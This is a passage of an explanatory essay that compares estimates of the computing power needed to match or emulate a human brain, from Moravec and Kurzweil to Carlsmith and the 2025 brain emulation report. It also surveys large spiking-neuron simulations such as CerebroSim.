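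His estimate of 10^16 calculations per second was for reproducing what each brain region does without simulating its individual cells. For an upload, which has to preserve one person's knowledge, skills and personality, he thought a computer might need to simulate single neurons and their parts. He assumed 10^14 connections, each able to act every five milliseconds, which gives about 10^16 synaptic events per second, and allowed 1,000 calculations for the complicated interactions around each event. This gives about 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times his first estimate.

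Estimates of the brain's memory differ even more. Kurzweil guessed that a person's functional memory holds about 10^13 bits, based on the 100,000 or so patterns that an expert knows in one field. For uploading a brain, he allowed 10^4 bits per connection, or 10^18 bits in all. That is over 1,000 times Moravec's estimate, which assumed the same number of synapses but only one byte for each.

Bostrom thought that people who understood neurons well enough to build a working brain out of simulated ones could probably replace groups of a thousand neurons with something simpler, and might get down to Moravec's 1,000 instructions per neuron. But he added that if they needed a working simulated brain to find those shortcuts, the first machine made this way would have to run without them. The lower figures would then apply to later machines.

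Kurzweil had come down to 10^14 by the time of his 2024 book, which is Moravec's figure from 1998.

### Neural networks as a new measuring stick

Later estimates scale up from functions performed by artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples through many layers of simple units. Some of these networks predict how the retina's output cells will fire in response to natural images, and are more accurate than older models. Carlsmith estimated that a network covering all million output cells would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Scaling this up to the whole brain by the same range of methods gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

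He was very unsure of this estimate, which depends heavily on the size of the image and on how networks built for a small number of cells would scale to a million. Researchers also designed these networks to predict the cells' behavior accurately, and nobody has shown that the task requires so many operations.

Carlsmith also based an estimate on the visual cortex. A neural network called EfficientNet-B2 sorts a photograph into one of 1,000 categories using about 10^9 floating point operations (FLOP). People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that rate the network needs about 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this figure up to the whole brain, he had to guess how much of the visual cortex a person uses for this kind of task and how much more computation the network would need to match a person at it.

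His middle guess was that the task uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the whole brain, and that matching full human ability at it would take 100 times as much computing. Multiplying 10^10 FLOP/s by 100 gives 10^12, and dividing that by the share of the brain used gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. His lowest and highest guesses widened the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

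Carlsmith was right to call his guesses "very made-up", because networks of that kind were easily fooled by image changes too small for a person to notice, and the visual cortex also helps with movement, prediction and learning. Still, the exercise is some evidence against very high estimates. An estimate well above 10^17 requires assuming that ordinary image recognition needs thousands of times more computing than the network used, or that it takes up a tiny fraction of the visual cortex.

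### Counting spikes through synapses

Carlsmith put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which starts from the brain's cells. The idea is that what happens inside a cell can affect a person's behavior only by changing the signals the cell sends to others, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Carlsmith counts each arrival of a spike at a synapse as one "spike through synapse", and estimates the total cost of them as

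synapses × spikes per second × FLOP for each spike through a synapse.

Carlsmith assumed 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses every second. In the simplest model, each spike adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes about one operation. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 operations in case the real effect is more complicated. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

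Carlsmith allowed between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether the receiving neuron fires. For 10^11 neurons, this also comes to between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. The upper end is enough to run a Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents through a neuron's outer membrane, treating the cell as a single compartment. He expected many computational neuroscientists to consider that unnecessarily detailed. Adding the two estimates at most doubles the total, which matters little in a range this wide.

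The firing rate explains much of the gap between this range and some older estimates. Kurzweil assumed 200 calculations per second in every connection, which is 200 to 2,000 times Carlsmith's average firing rate. If neurons rarely fire, a program can avoid nearly all of those calculations by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. A program that updated every synapse a thousand times per second, with one operation per update, would need 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for the synapses alone. Whether the extra updates are needed depends on whether synapses do something important between spikes.

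The computation needed for learning is more uncertain. Synapses become stronger or weaker with experience, neurons change their electrical properties, and connections grow and die. Various models of these changes fit within 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, and many of the changes are slow enough that a computer would not need to calculate them often. Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted, but not all, were sympathetic to the view that this range covers learning.

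The range may also be too high. Neurons are noisy, and large groups of them often vary together in only a few ways, so modelling each one separately may waste computation. The brain evolved with slow, unreliable parts and limits on energy and skull size, and evolution could not start again with a better design, as engineers can.

Counting parts can also exaggerate how much useful work a machine does. A single floating point operation on a chip consists of many smaller logical steps, so counting every transistor switch as an operation would greatly overestimate the chip's speed. Counting synapses could overestimate the brain's computation in the same way. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower figures stronger than those for higher ones, though he noted that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that it is necessary.

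### What 20 watts can pay for

Physics offers a limit that doesn't depend on understanding neurons. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, equal to

k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, about 310 kelvins, the minimum is roughly 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits each second.

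Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits, because the inputs usually can't be recovered from the result. If each floating point operation erased only one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's energy supply could do at most 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If each operation erased eight bits, the limit would be about 10^21, and with the circuits that chips now use for multiplication it would be about 10^19.

These limits apply to a computer that uses as much energy as a brain. They don't strictly limit how many operations a computer needs to match one, since a physical process that uses little energy can take many operations to simulate. Stirring a cup of tea takes very little energy, but a computer would need an enormous number of operations to follow every eddy. A computer could also, in theory, do complicated calculations while erasing very few bits.

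The brain doesn't appear to be anywhere near the limit. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match it, the brain has 2 × 10^-14 joules for each of those operations, nearly seven million times the minimum for erasing one bit. Even at the highest estimate of 10^15 spikes through synapses per second, each spike would have to require about seven million operations for the total to exceed 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Several experts Carlsmith interviewed were quite confident that the true figure is far below the limit. He thought they were probably right, though more because living tissue is unlikely to be that efficient than because of Landauer's principle itself.

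### Estimates from communication

Large computers often spend more time and energy moving data than calculating with it. As a machine grows, the number of connections its processors need to exchange data quickly rises faster than the number of processors. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* gives this as a reason to compare brains and computers by how well they move data internally. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a large random network.

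AI Impacts treated each spike through a synapse as following one link, and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 traversed edges per second (TEPS). Eight leading supercomputers each had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a V100, a single graphics chip that performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. He thought the brain's communication looked similar to the chip's or somewhat worse, which suggests that the brain performs 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

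The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith had checked neither. I trust the supercomputer ratio less, because it is valid only if a brain has the same balance between calculation and communication as a machine built mainly to calculate. If the brain devotes more resources to communication, as its huge number of connections suggests, it should have fewer FLOP/s for each TEPS, and the estimate is too high.

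### Is a single neuron a computer in its own right?

The lower estimates would all be too low if each neuron did a great deal of computing internally. A minority at the 1992 workshop that Vinge cited suspected this, and some researchers had proposed mechanisms. Michael Conrad argued that molecules in a cell process information by fitting their shapes together. Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues modelled the protein filaments that support a cell as networks that might compute. The philosopher Paul Thagard later argued that hormones, proteins and other molecules matter to thought, so a count of neurons and synapses misses much of what the brain does.

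Thagard is surely right that molecules matter, since alcohol, for example, affects thinking, but a process can matter a great deal without taking much computing to model. If a hormone spreads slowly through the brain and affects millions of neurons in the same way, a program could represent it with a single number, updated every second or so. Carlsmith considered a range of signals beyond the standard ones, including other chemicals, other kinds of cell and local electric fields. Compared with spikes, each was slower, less precisely targeted, less common or less clearly relevant to what people can do. He concluded that they probably wouldn't add much to the total computation.

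Computation inside molecules or filaments is harder to dismiss this way, because it could be both fast and local. It would still have to affect when the neuron fires, or some other signal to its neighbours. A neuron that fires once per second, with timing that matters to the nearest millisecond, sends only about ten bits per second. A small output doesn't rule out a large computation, since a chess program can run for an hour and then output a single move. But anyone who proposes a vast hidden computation needs to show what difference it makes to the output.

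The most extravagant versions of the idea that proteins compute would require more energy than the brain has. If each of 10^11 neurons contained a billion protein molecules, and each molecule erased one bit a thousand times per second, the brain would erase 10^23 bits per second. Even at the theoretical minimum energy per bit, that would take about 14 times the brain's 20 watts, without counting the energy needed to keep the cells alive. A neuron therefore can't be a conventional computer with a billion fast processors, but proteins could do much less than this and still matter, or could compute without erasing bits.

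The best evidence that neurons are complicated comes from a study that first appeared in 2019 and was published in 2021. David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to reproduce how one neuron responds to the signals arriving at its synapses. The neuron was a detailed computer model of a large cell from a rat's cortex. The network needed five to eight layers to match the neuron's responses to the nearest millisecond. When the researchers removed NMDA receptors from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

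A point neuron can't do what that cell model does. The extra complexity comes largely from the dendrites, the branches that receive most of a neuron's signals, where nearby inputs can strengthen one another before they reach the cell body. Carlsmith calculated that running such a network for every neuron might take about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^10 per neuron, which is 10,000 times the most he had allowed.

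There are good reasons to doubt that the brain requires this much computation. The researchers found a network that works, which doesn't rule out a program that behaves the same way but needs far less computation, and Carlsmith's upper allowance already covers some simplified models of dendrites. A brain also might not need each cell's spikes to be accurate to the millisecond. Sandberg and Bostrom's standard for emulation permits errors smaller than the brain's own noise, and a brain that depended on every detail of every spike would presumably be fragile. Finally, if cells performed the network's arithmetic step by step, they would have to be almost impossibly efficient, because at 10^21 operations per second, 20 watts would leave each operation only about seven times the minimum energy for erasing one bit.

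Neurons are complex even if these replies are right. The replies weaken the case for a very high estimate mainly when the goal is a machine that performs as well as a person, because such a machine can work without dendrites. But if dendrites affect which memories a particular person keeps or how they react, an emulation of that person's brain has to include those effects, however much computation that takes. How the required computation rises with the level of detail is a question for whole brain emulation.

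### How confident Carlsmith was

Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10^21, a million times as much, is needed. He stressed that he isn't a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus, and that the people who agreed to talk to him were probably more sympathetic to low estimates than the field as a whole.

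His figures also assume a computer with enough memory and fast enough connections to keep its processors busy. In practice, simulations often run short of these before they run short of processing power. Storing the strengths of all the synapses in Eugene Izhikevich's brain simulation would have taken 10,000 terabytes, 100 times the memory Moravec allowed for a human brain. Izhikevich didn't have that much, so his program had to recompute the simulated brain's anatomy at every step. Brains store long-term memories in the same place as they compute, whereas a conventional computer has to move data between memory and processor.

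Software is the largest obstacle to matching a person's abilities on a computer. The Fugaku supercomputer of 2020 did about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, but nobody could make it do what a person does. Creating the software can also take far more computation than running it. An image-recognition network called ResNet-152 uses about 10^10 operations to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer could therefore be fast enough to run a program as capable as a person years before anyone had enough computing power to train one.

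### The estimates together

In the table, one instruction or calculation counts as roughly one floating point operation. Most of the figures are for matching what a brain does, so they can't be compared directly with those for simulating its cells. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues arrived at the same figure for a human-scale simulation as Kurzweil had for an upload twenty years earlier, though they used a different method.

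| Estimate | What it is for | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| McCarthy, 1976 | Human-level intelligence with good enough programs | About 10^6 |
| Moravec, early 1970s, from switching operations | Matching the brain's function | 10^12 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s, retina scaled by neurons | Matching the brain's function | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998, retina scaled by volume | Matching the brain's function | 10^14 |
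| Carlsmith, Moravec's retina figure scaled in several ways | Matching the brain's function | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2001, from connections | Matching the brain's function | 2 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, from simulated regions | Matching the brain's function | 10^14 to 10^15, raised to 10^16 for caution |
| Kurzweil, 2024 | Matching the brain's function | 10^14 |
| Carlsmith, neural networks that model the retina | Matching the brain's function | 10^16 to 10^20 |
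| Carlsmith, neural networks that recognise images | Matching the brain's function | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, from spikes and neurons | Modelling signals well enough to match performance | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Christiano, from communication | Matching the brain's function | 10^14 or less |
| AI Impacts, from communication | Matching the brain's function | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, upload | Copying one person | 10^19 |
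| Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | Simulating as many neurons as a human brain has | 10^19 |
| Carlsmith, from Beniaguev and colleagues' network | Reproducing each neuron's response in detail | About 10^21 |
| Landauer's principle | The most an ideal computer could do on 20 watts | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21, depending on bits erased per operation |

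## What whole brain emulation would require

Emulating a brain requires reproducing the brain's own method, including any wasteful or poorly understood parts, while a machine that only has to match human abilities can use any method that works. Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s was probably enough to match human abilities, but a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain takes about 10,000 times that.

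Copying also takes far more data than imitation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model could convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds far too little information to work out the state of its writer's brain, so the data have to come from the brain itself.

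Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulating a brain requires knowing its parts, how they connect and the rules by which they change from moment to moment, but not why the whole arrangement produces thought. They concede that researchers need some understanding of function in practice to decide which data matter and how to test the result.

### From a preserved brain to a running model

The first step in the 2008 roadmap is scanning, and the main method destroys the brain. Technicians would fix the tissue with chemicals or freeze it, cut it into pieces and image every piece. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), so the images need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. The scan would miss any ongoing electrical activity, so the emulation would probably have no memory of the time just before the scan. Sandberg and Bostrom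 don't expect the loss of this activity to erase the person, since people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity temporarily stopped.

Software then has to turn the images into a network. It corrects distortions, fills in lost sections and traces each neuron from slice to slice. A fibre one millimetre long passes through 50,000 images if they are 20 nanometres apart, so even a very low error rate can break the trace or join it to the wrong cell. The software must also find the synapses, classify the cells and estimate parameters, such as how strongly each synapse acts on the next neuron. It would have to do much of this as the images arrive. By the 2008 estimates, a full set of electron microscope images would take up a billion terabytes even when compressed, about 100,000 times as much as a model of the brain's electrical activity.

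Estimating the parameters is the least certain part. Researchers can infer some of them from shape. For example, a synapse made by a smooth neuron of a particular form is probably inhibitory. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a 2021 study showing that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of the mouse cortex. In 2008 nobody knew how much else researchers could infer from images, and one of Sandberg and Bostrom's milestones was to demonstrate that such inference was possible.

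The third stage is to run the model, which takes memory, processing power and fast communication between processors. The fastest nerve signals cross the brain in about a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a real-time emulation running on computers farther apart than that would have delays that a brain doesn't.

The emulation also needs a body and surroundings, either simulated or robotic, because people deprived of sensation or movement develop intellectual and perceptual problems within days. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a detailed body would take about 10^14 FLOP/s, and surroundings that would convince all the senses several times that. The total is less than a thousandth of what they allowed for the simplest emulation with spiking neurons.

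Fitting the brain to the body is harder, since the spinal cord also learns. The cord has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain, so scanning it too would add almost no work. If a team used a standard cord instead, the emulated person might be practically paralysed for months of subjective time while the brain and cord adapted to each other.

Sandberg and Bostrom would try the process on a worm or an insect first, then on mice, larger mammals and finally people. They suggest training an animal before scanning it, then checking whether the emulation still responds as trained. This is a better test than looking for lifelike behaviour, because a generic model of the species might behave like a real animal but would lack that animal's training.

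### Scale separation

No practical computer could follow every atom in a brain, so whole brain emulation depends on scale separation, the assumption that a model can summarise what happens below some level of detail without losing the function of the larger parts. This assumption holds when the two levels differ enough in size, speed or energy. For instance, a programmer can emulate an old computer by tracking its bits, without simulating the currents in its wires. The assumption fails in a turbulent fluid, where nobody can predict the large movements without following the small ones.

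Sandberg and Bostrom suggest several places where the brain might allow such a cut-off. A model might replace the chemistry inside a synapse with a simple rule for how the synapse responds and changes, or track the concentration of a substance instead of its individual molecules. They think it less likely that a model could treat small columns of cortical neurons as single units. If there is no suitable cut-off, whole brain emulation isn't feasible.

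The evidence on how much detail an emulation needs is mixed. Experimenters have influenced an animal's decisions about what it senses by stimulating a single neuron. This counts against models that track only the average activity of large groups, but it doesn't show that the details inside a neuron matter beyond their effect on its spikes. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap, told Muehlhauser in a 2014 interview that the brain does a lot to make itself predictable, such as sending spikes in bursts and using redundant groups of neurons. A brain that works this way can probably tolerate a good deal of random variation among its molecules, but a modeller would still need to know which regular effects are safe to leave out. Sandberg and Bostrom expected to find out how much detail is needed by emulating small pieces of nervous system at different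 levels of detail and comparing them with the originals.

### What each level of detail would cost

The roadmap's levels of detail range from whole functional modules down to quantum interactions. More detailed models generally require more computing but less understanding of the brain.

A spiking network model represents neurons, their spikes and the changing state of their synapses. An electrophysiological model adds the voltages, currents and ion channels (pores that let charged particles through) in many small compartments of each cell. The metabolome level adds the concentrations of small molecules such as neurotransmitters, and the proteome level adds proteins and gene activity. Still finer models add the states of protein complexes, then their positions in the cell and finally individual molecules.

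To estimate processing demand, Sandberg and Bostrom multiplied the number of things in the model by the operations per update and the updates per second. At the metabolome level, they assumed 10^18 concentrations, 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates per second, for a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. They then calculated when $1 million would buy enough hardware to emulate a human brain in real time. Price-performance was improving tenfold every 3.7 years for supercomputers, every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 4.8 years for memory.

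| Level of detail | Processing (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) | Memory affordable | Processing affordable, supercomputer trend | Processing affordable, ordinary-computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2019 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2029 | 2044 | 2087 |
| Proteome | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2034 | 2048 | 2093 |
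| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2038 | 2052 | 2100 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2043 | 2063 | 2119 |
| Individual molecules | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 2069 | 2111 | 2201 |

A computer needs both the memory and the processing power, so the later of the two dates applies. On the supercomputer trend, that is 2044 for the metabolome, not 2029. A project with $1 billion could afford the processing about 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other. These dates are only for buying a computer and don't include the time it might take to scan a brain or learn how its parts behave.

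The first row seems to contain an error. Sandberg and Bostrom allowed 10^15 connections, ten operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, which makes 10^19 FLOP/s, not 10^18. Correcting it would move 2019 to about 2023 and 2042 to about 2048. Their estimates were rough, and they pointed out that a tenfold error shifts a date by only about five years. Choosing the wrong level of detail matters more, because it could shift the date by decades.

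The workshop didn't narrow the choice much. In an informal poll, participants generally agreed that the sufficient level lay somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome. Two were more optimistic about abstract models. Two others thought the first emulations might have to represent the states or positions of protein complexes, although later ones could work with far less detail. John Fiala, who proposed the scheme of levels, thought that capturing an individual brain would take at least a spiking network, and that capturing everything ion channels and proteins contribute would probably take the metabolome or a more detailed level.

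I would not give the poll much weight. The roadmap names 13 participants, including philosophers and the economist Robin Hanson, and people who accept an invitation to a brain emulation workshop probably think emulation is more feasible than most neuroscientists do. Even if the consensus is right, processing demand varies by a factor of ten million within that range, and the date falls anywhere from 2019 to 2044 on one trend and from 2042 to 2087 on the other. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology is enough. On the ordinary-computer trend, that is true only for a project with about $1 billion, which could afford the processing in 2049.

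They also considered which technology might arrive last. If it is hardware, people will see emulations of larger and larger animals and have time to prepare. If it is a way to interpret scans or model neurons, computers might already be more than fast enough when someone finds it, and researchers could go from simple animals to people quite suddenly.

### Koene's objection

Koene told Muehlhauser that the 2008 report was not a roadmap, and that the people involved in it largely agreed. He said it dealt almost entirely with acquiring data about structure and left out system identification. System identification means treating a component as a black box, recording its input and output signals, and finding the function that turns one into the other. His example was Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories. Berger fitted mathematical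 functions to the signals in the tissue so that a device could do the same job.

Koene thought the right level of detail depended on which signals matter, which a modeller has to decide first. Similarly, someone studying a computer chip would record its ones and zeros and ignore its heat. He guessed that an emulation would work mostly at one level of detail and use finer detail only in some places. He also thought it would need extensive recordings of living brains as well as scans of dead ones.

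The objection is partly fair. Sandberg and Bostrom listed parameter estimation as a necessary step and named how to infer function from scans as an open question. But they gave no worked-out method for doing so, and they based their dates only on hardware trends. The objection therefore weakens their dates more than their outline of the process.

Zanichelli and colleagues give system identification much more weight in the 2025 report, treating recording the brain's activity as one of three core capabilities, along with mapping its structure and modelling it. They also explain why recording alone is often not enough. Suppose neurons A and B always fire together when an animal sees a light, and neuron C fires just afterwards. The recording is the same whether A drives C, B drives C or both do. An experimenter can test whether A drives C by making A fire alone. Optogenetics, in which researchers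 make chosen neurons sensitive to light, allows them to do this with many cells.

This description of the problem takes Koene's objection into account, but it doesn't yet offer a solution. Nobody can record every neuron in a mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect that to change in the foreseeable future. They propose to study small animals whose structure and activity researchers can measure together, learn how one predicts the other, and apply the result to mammals. It is uncertain whether the result would carry over. Koene warned that the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* don't fire spikes, and that its 302 neurons differ so much from one another that they are more like 302 brain regions. He considered the fruit fly a much better comparison.

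System identification also requires computation, and nobody has reliably estimated how much. Zanichelli and colleagues give figures only for running a finished model, because the computation needed to fit one to data varies too much with the model, the data and the method.

### The hardware estimates of 2025

The table sets the newer estimates beside the two cheapest rows from 2008.

| Model | Processing | Memory |
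|---|---|---|
| Human spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 1 exaFLOP/s | 8 petabytes |
| Human electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | 10,000 exaFLOP/s | 10 petabytes |
| Human-scale model, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | About 10 exaFLOP/s | 1 to 3 petabytes |
| Mouse model, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 | 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s | 1 to 2 terabytes |

Zanichelli and colleagues based their calculations on two kinds of model. The simpler one has point neurons and fixed synapses. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, describes the electrical currents in each, and lets synapses grow weaker or stronger for a few seconds after use.

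Simulating synapses takes most of the processing. A conventional simulation updates every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per second, even when nothing has happened. With 10^14 synapses and ten operations per update, the synapses alone take 10^19 FLOP/s, or 10 exaFLOP/s. A point neuron needs only 4 to 40 operations per millisecond, so simulating 86 billion of them takes less than a thousandth as much processing.

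Zanichelli and colleagues think an event-driven program, which updates synapses only when spikes arrive, could reduce the total by a few orders of magnitude, though it works less well for neurons whose currents change continuously and for dense, very active networks.

This may explain an inconsistency in the 2025 figures. One illustration in the full report gives about 0.1 petaFLOP/s for a mouse brain, at most a fiftieth of the headline figure. Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, allows 1 to 10 million operations per second for each neuron with its synapses, or less than 1 exaFLOP/s for a human brain. The lower figures would make sense for event-driven programs, but neither work presents them that way. The processing estimate is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten to a hundred even for these simple models.

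In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought processing would be a more serious problem than memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory is now the more serious problem, because peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while the speed of moving data has grown only 1.6-fold within memory and 1.4-fold between chips. El Capitan, a recent American supercomputer, is about 42,000 times as fast as Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only 540 times the memory.

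El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of memory would hold the human-scale model, but the data also have to reach the processors in time. By the lower estimate for the mouse, a single top graphics chip could do all the arithmetic, but its 288 gigabytes of memory would hold less than a third of the model. The model would fit on four to seven chips, but spikes would then have to travel constantly between them. When researchers ran a human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics chips, the connections slowed it to a 120th of real time, according to Schons, so simulating one day would take four months.

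### If the assumptions fail

The number of compartments in each neuron could change the processing estimate most. Five compartments per neuron, each needing about 1,000 operations per millisecond, would add about 0.4 exaFLOP/s to a human-scale model. Five hundred would add about 43 exaFLOP/s, over four times the 2025 estimate. The 2008 electrophysiology row uses about 10,000 compartments per neuron, which is the main reason it is a thousand times higher than the 2025 estimate. If an emulation has to reproduce what happens in each small branch of a neuron, the 2008 figure is the better guide.

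Neither of the 2025 models includes long-term changes in synapses, so neither could form new memories. Such a model might reproduce a person's existing habits for a while, but it would fail the roadmap's standard for a species-generic emulation, which must be able to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that simulating the growth and remodelling of synapses would require little extra processing. Finding the rules that govern these changes is harder, because the changes take hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions that are difficult to watch in living tissue.

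Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how neurons respond, often across a wide area. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation would very likely need all of them, including any not yet discovered, but rated implementing them a minor problem. They were probably right about the computing but too optimistic about the data. They knew of more than 200 neuromodulators in 2008. By 2025, researchers had reliable sensors for only about 12 to 15, and electron microscope images show little of the chemistry that determines how a cell will respond to neuromodulators.

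Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, may also process information. If they do so in fine detail, memory needs would rise at least tenfold, to between 10 and 30 petabytes for the human-scale model. Processing needs would rise less, because signals in glia change over seconds, so a program could update them much less often.

Schons would call a model biologically faithful only if it had multi-compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting neuromodulators, non-neural cells and a virtual body. The estimate of 10 exaFLOP/s is for a much simpler model.

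The consequences would be worst if scale separation failed at the level of cells and synapses and an emulation had to track proteins. It would then need 10^26 FLOP/s according to the 2008 table, ten million times the 2025 estimate. At the rates of improvement that Sandberg and Bostrom used, computers would take about 26 more years to reach that speed on the supercomputer trend and 45 more on the other trend. Researchers would also need another way to scan, because electron microscopes can't record the proteins throughout a brain. If they had already destroyed a brain to map its synapses, they might be unable to recover the missing information about its proteins.

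## What has been simulated and what has been mapped

Researchers have simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, and they have mapped the complete wiring of worms and flies, but nobody has combined the two at a large scale. The biggest simulations use wiring that a program generates from averages. Complete maps exist only for animals with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and a model built from one lacks most of the information about how each neuron behaves.

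### Large simulations with invented wiring

A supercomputer consists of many computers, called nodes, that exchange data over a fast network. The table lists four large simulations and the machines that ran them.

| Simulation | Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test network, 2013 | K computer, 82,944 processors | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | Point neurons | About 2,400 times slower than real time |
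| Digital human brain, 2024 | 14,012 graphics chips | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point neurons | 120 times slower than real time |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysically detailed | 7.31 petaFLOP/s |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | LineShine, 18,432 nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point neurons | 24.44 petaFLOP/s |

In 2013, Japanese and German researchers ran a program called NEST on Japan's K computer, then one of the fastest in the world, to find out whether the program could use the whole machine. Their network had about 2 per cent as many neurons as a human brain, connected at random, and the computer needed 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, put NEST's largest benchmark networks at about 10^9 neurons and 10^13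 synapses, roughly the size of the 2013 network.

In 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the human-scale simulation that slow connections limited to a 120th of real-time speed. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), it covered about five minutes of activity, so the machine must have run for about ten hours. The team gave each neuron an average of about 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number, and extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain. MRI can't show individual neurons, let alone the synapses between them. Golosio and colleagues add that the program doesn't store information about individual synapses.

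The mouse simulation on Fugaku, another Japanese supercomputer, has far fewer neurons but much more detail in each. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives its estimated speed as 7.31 petaFLOP/s, or about 800 million operations per second for each neuron. That is nearly 3,000 times as many as in the paper's own human-scale simulation. The number of neurons is therefore a poor measure of how close a simulation comes to a brain, since a team can simulate more neurons by making each one simpler.

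JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, may be able to run a network as large as the human cortex. Golosio and colleagues project that a version of NEST for graphics chips will fit 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on it. Their largest actual run used 1,024 chips on Leonardo, an Italian machine, with about 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses. To estimate larger sizes, they had four chips build their share of a bigger network without simulating any activity. This shows how much memory and construction time the network would need, but not how fast thousands of chips could exchange spikes.

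The same program also ran a model of 32 visual areas of a macaque's cortex, with 4.1 million neurons, about 15 times slower than real time. Golosio and colleagues validated the result by comparing the model's spikes with those from an earlier version of the software. This is the right way to check a program for mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the model behaves like a real macaque's cortex.

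### CerebroSim

CerebroSim is the largest of these simulations. Feng and colleagues, who describe it in a preprint, ran it on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. The program reached 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1.1 per cent of the combined theoretical peak of the nodes they used, which is about 2.2 exaFLOP/s.

The percentage is low largely because, when a spike arrives, the computer has to look up synapses scattered across its memory and then does very little arithmetic with each. The messages that carry spikes between processors are also small, averaging 357 bytes, while the network works best with packets of 4,000 to 8,000 bytes. By Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second for a human brain, the peak speed of these nodes equals about 22,000 brains, but the speed they sustained equals only about 240. Forecasts based on peak speed can therefore be badly wrong about when a machine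 could run a brain simulation.

CerebroSim shows that an existing machine can hold and update a network with as many neurons as a human brain. Feng and colleagues enlarged the model as they increased the machine from 144 nodes to 18,432, and the main part of the simulation kept 91 per cent of its efficiency. Communication between processors, which had greatly slowed the Fudan simulation, mostly took place while the processors were doing other work.

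The wiring is much less like a brain's. The program builds it in four steps:

1. A brain scan divides the brain into 19,968 blocks, called voxels, of which 18,432 cover the cortex.
2. Each voxel receives neurons in proportion to its volume of grey matter. The average is about 870,000 neurons in a cortical voxel and 46 million in each of the others.
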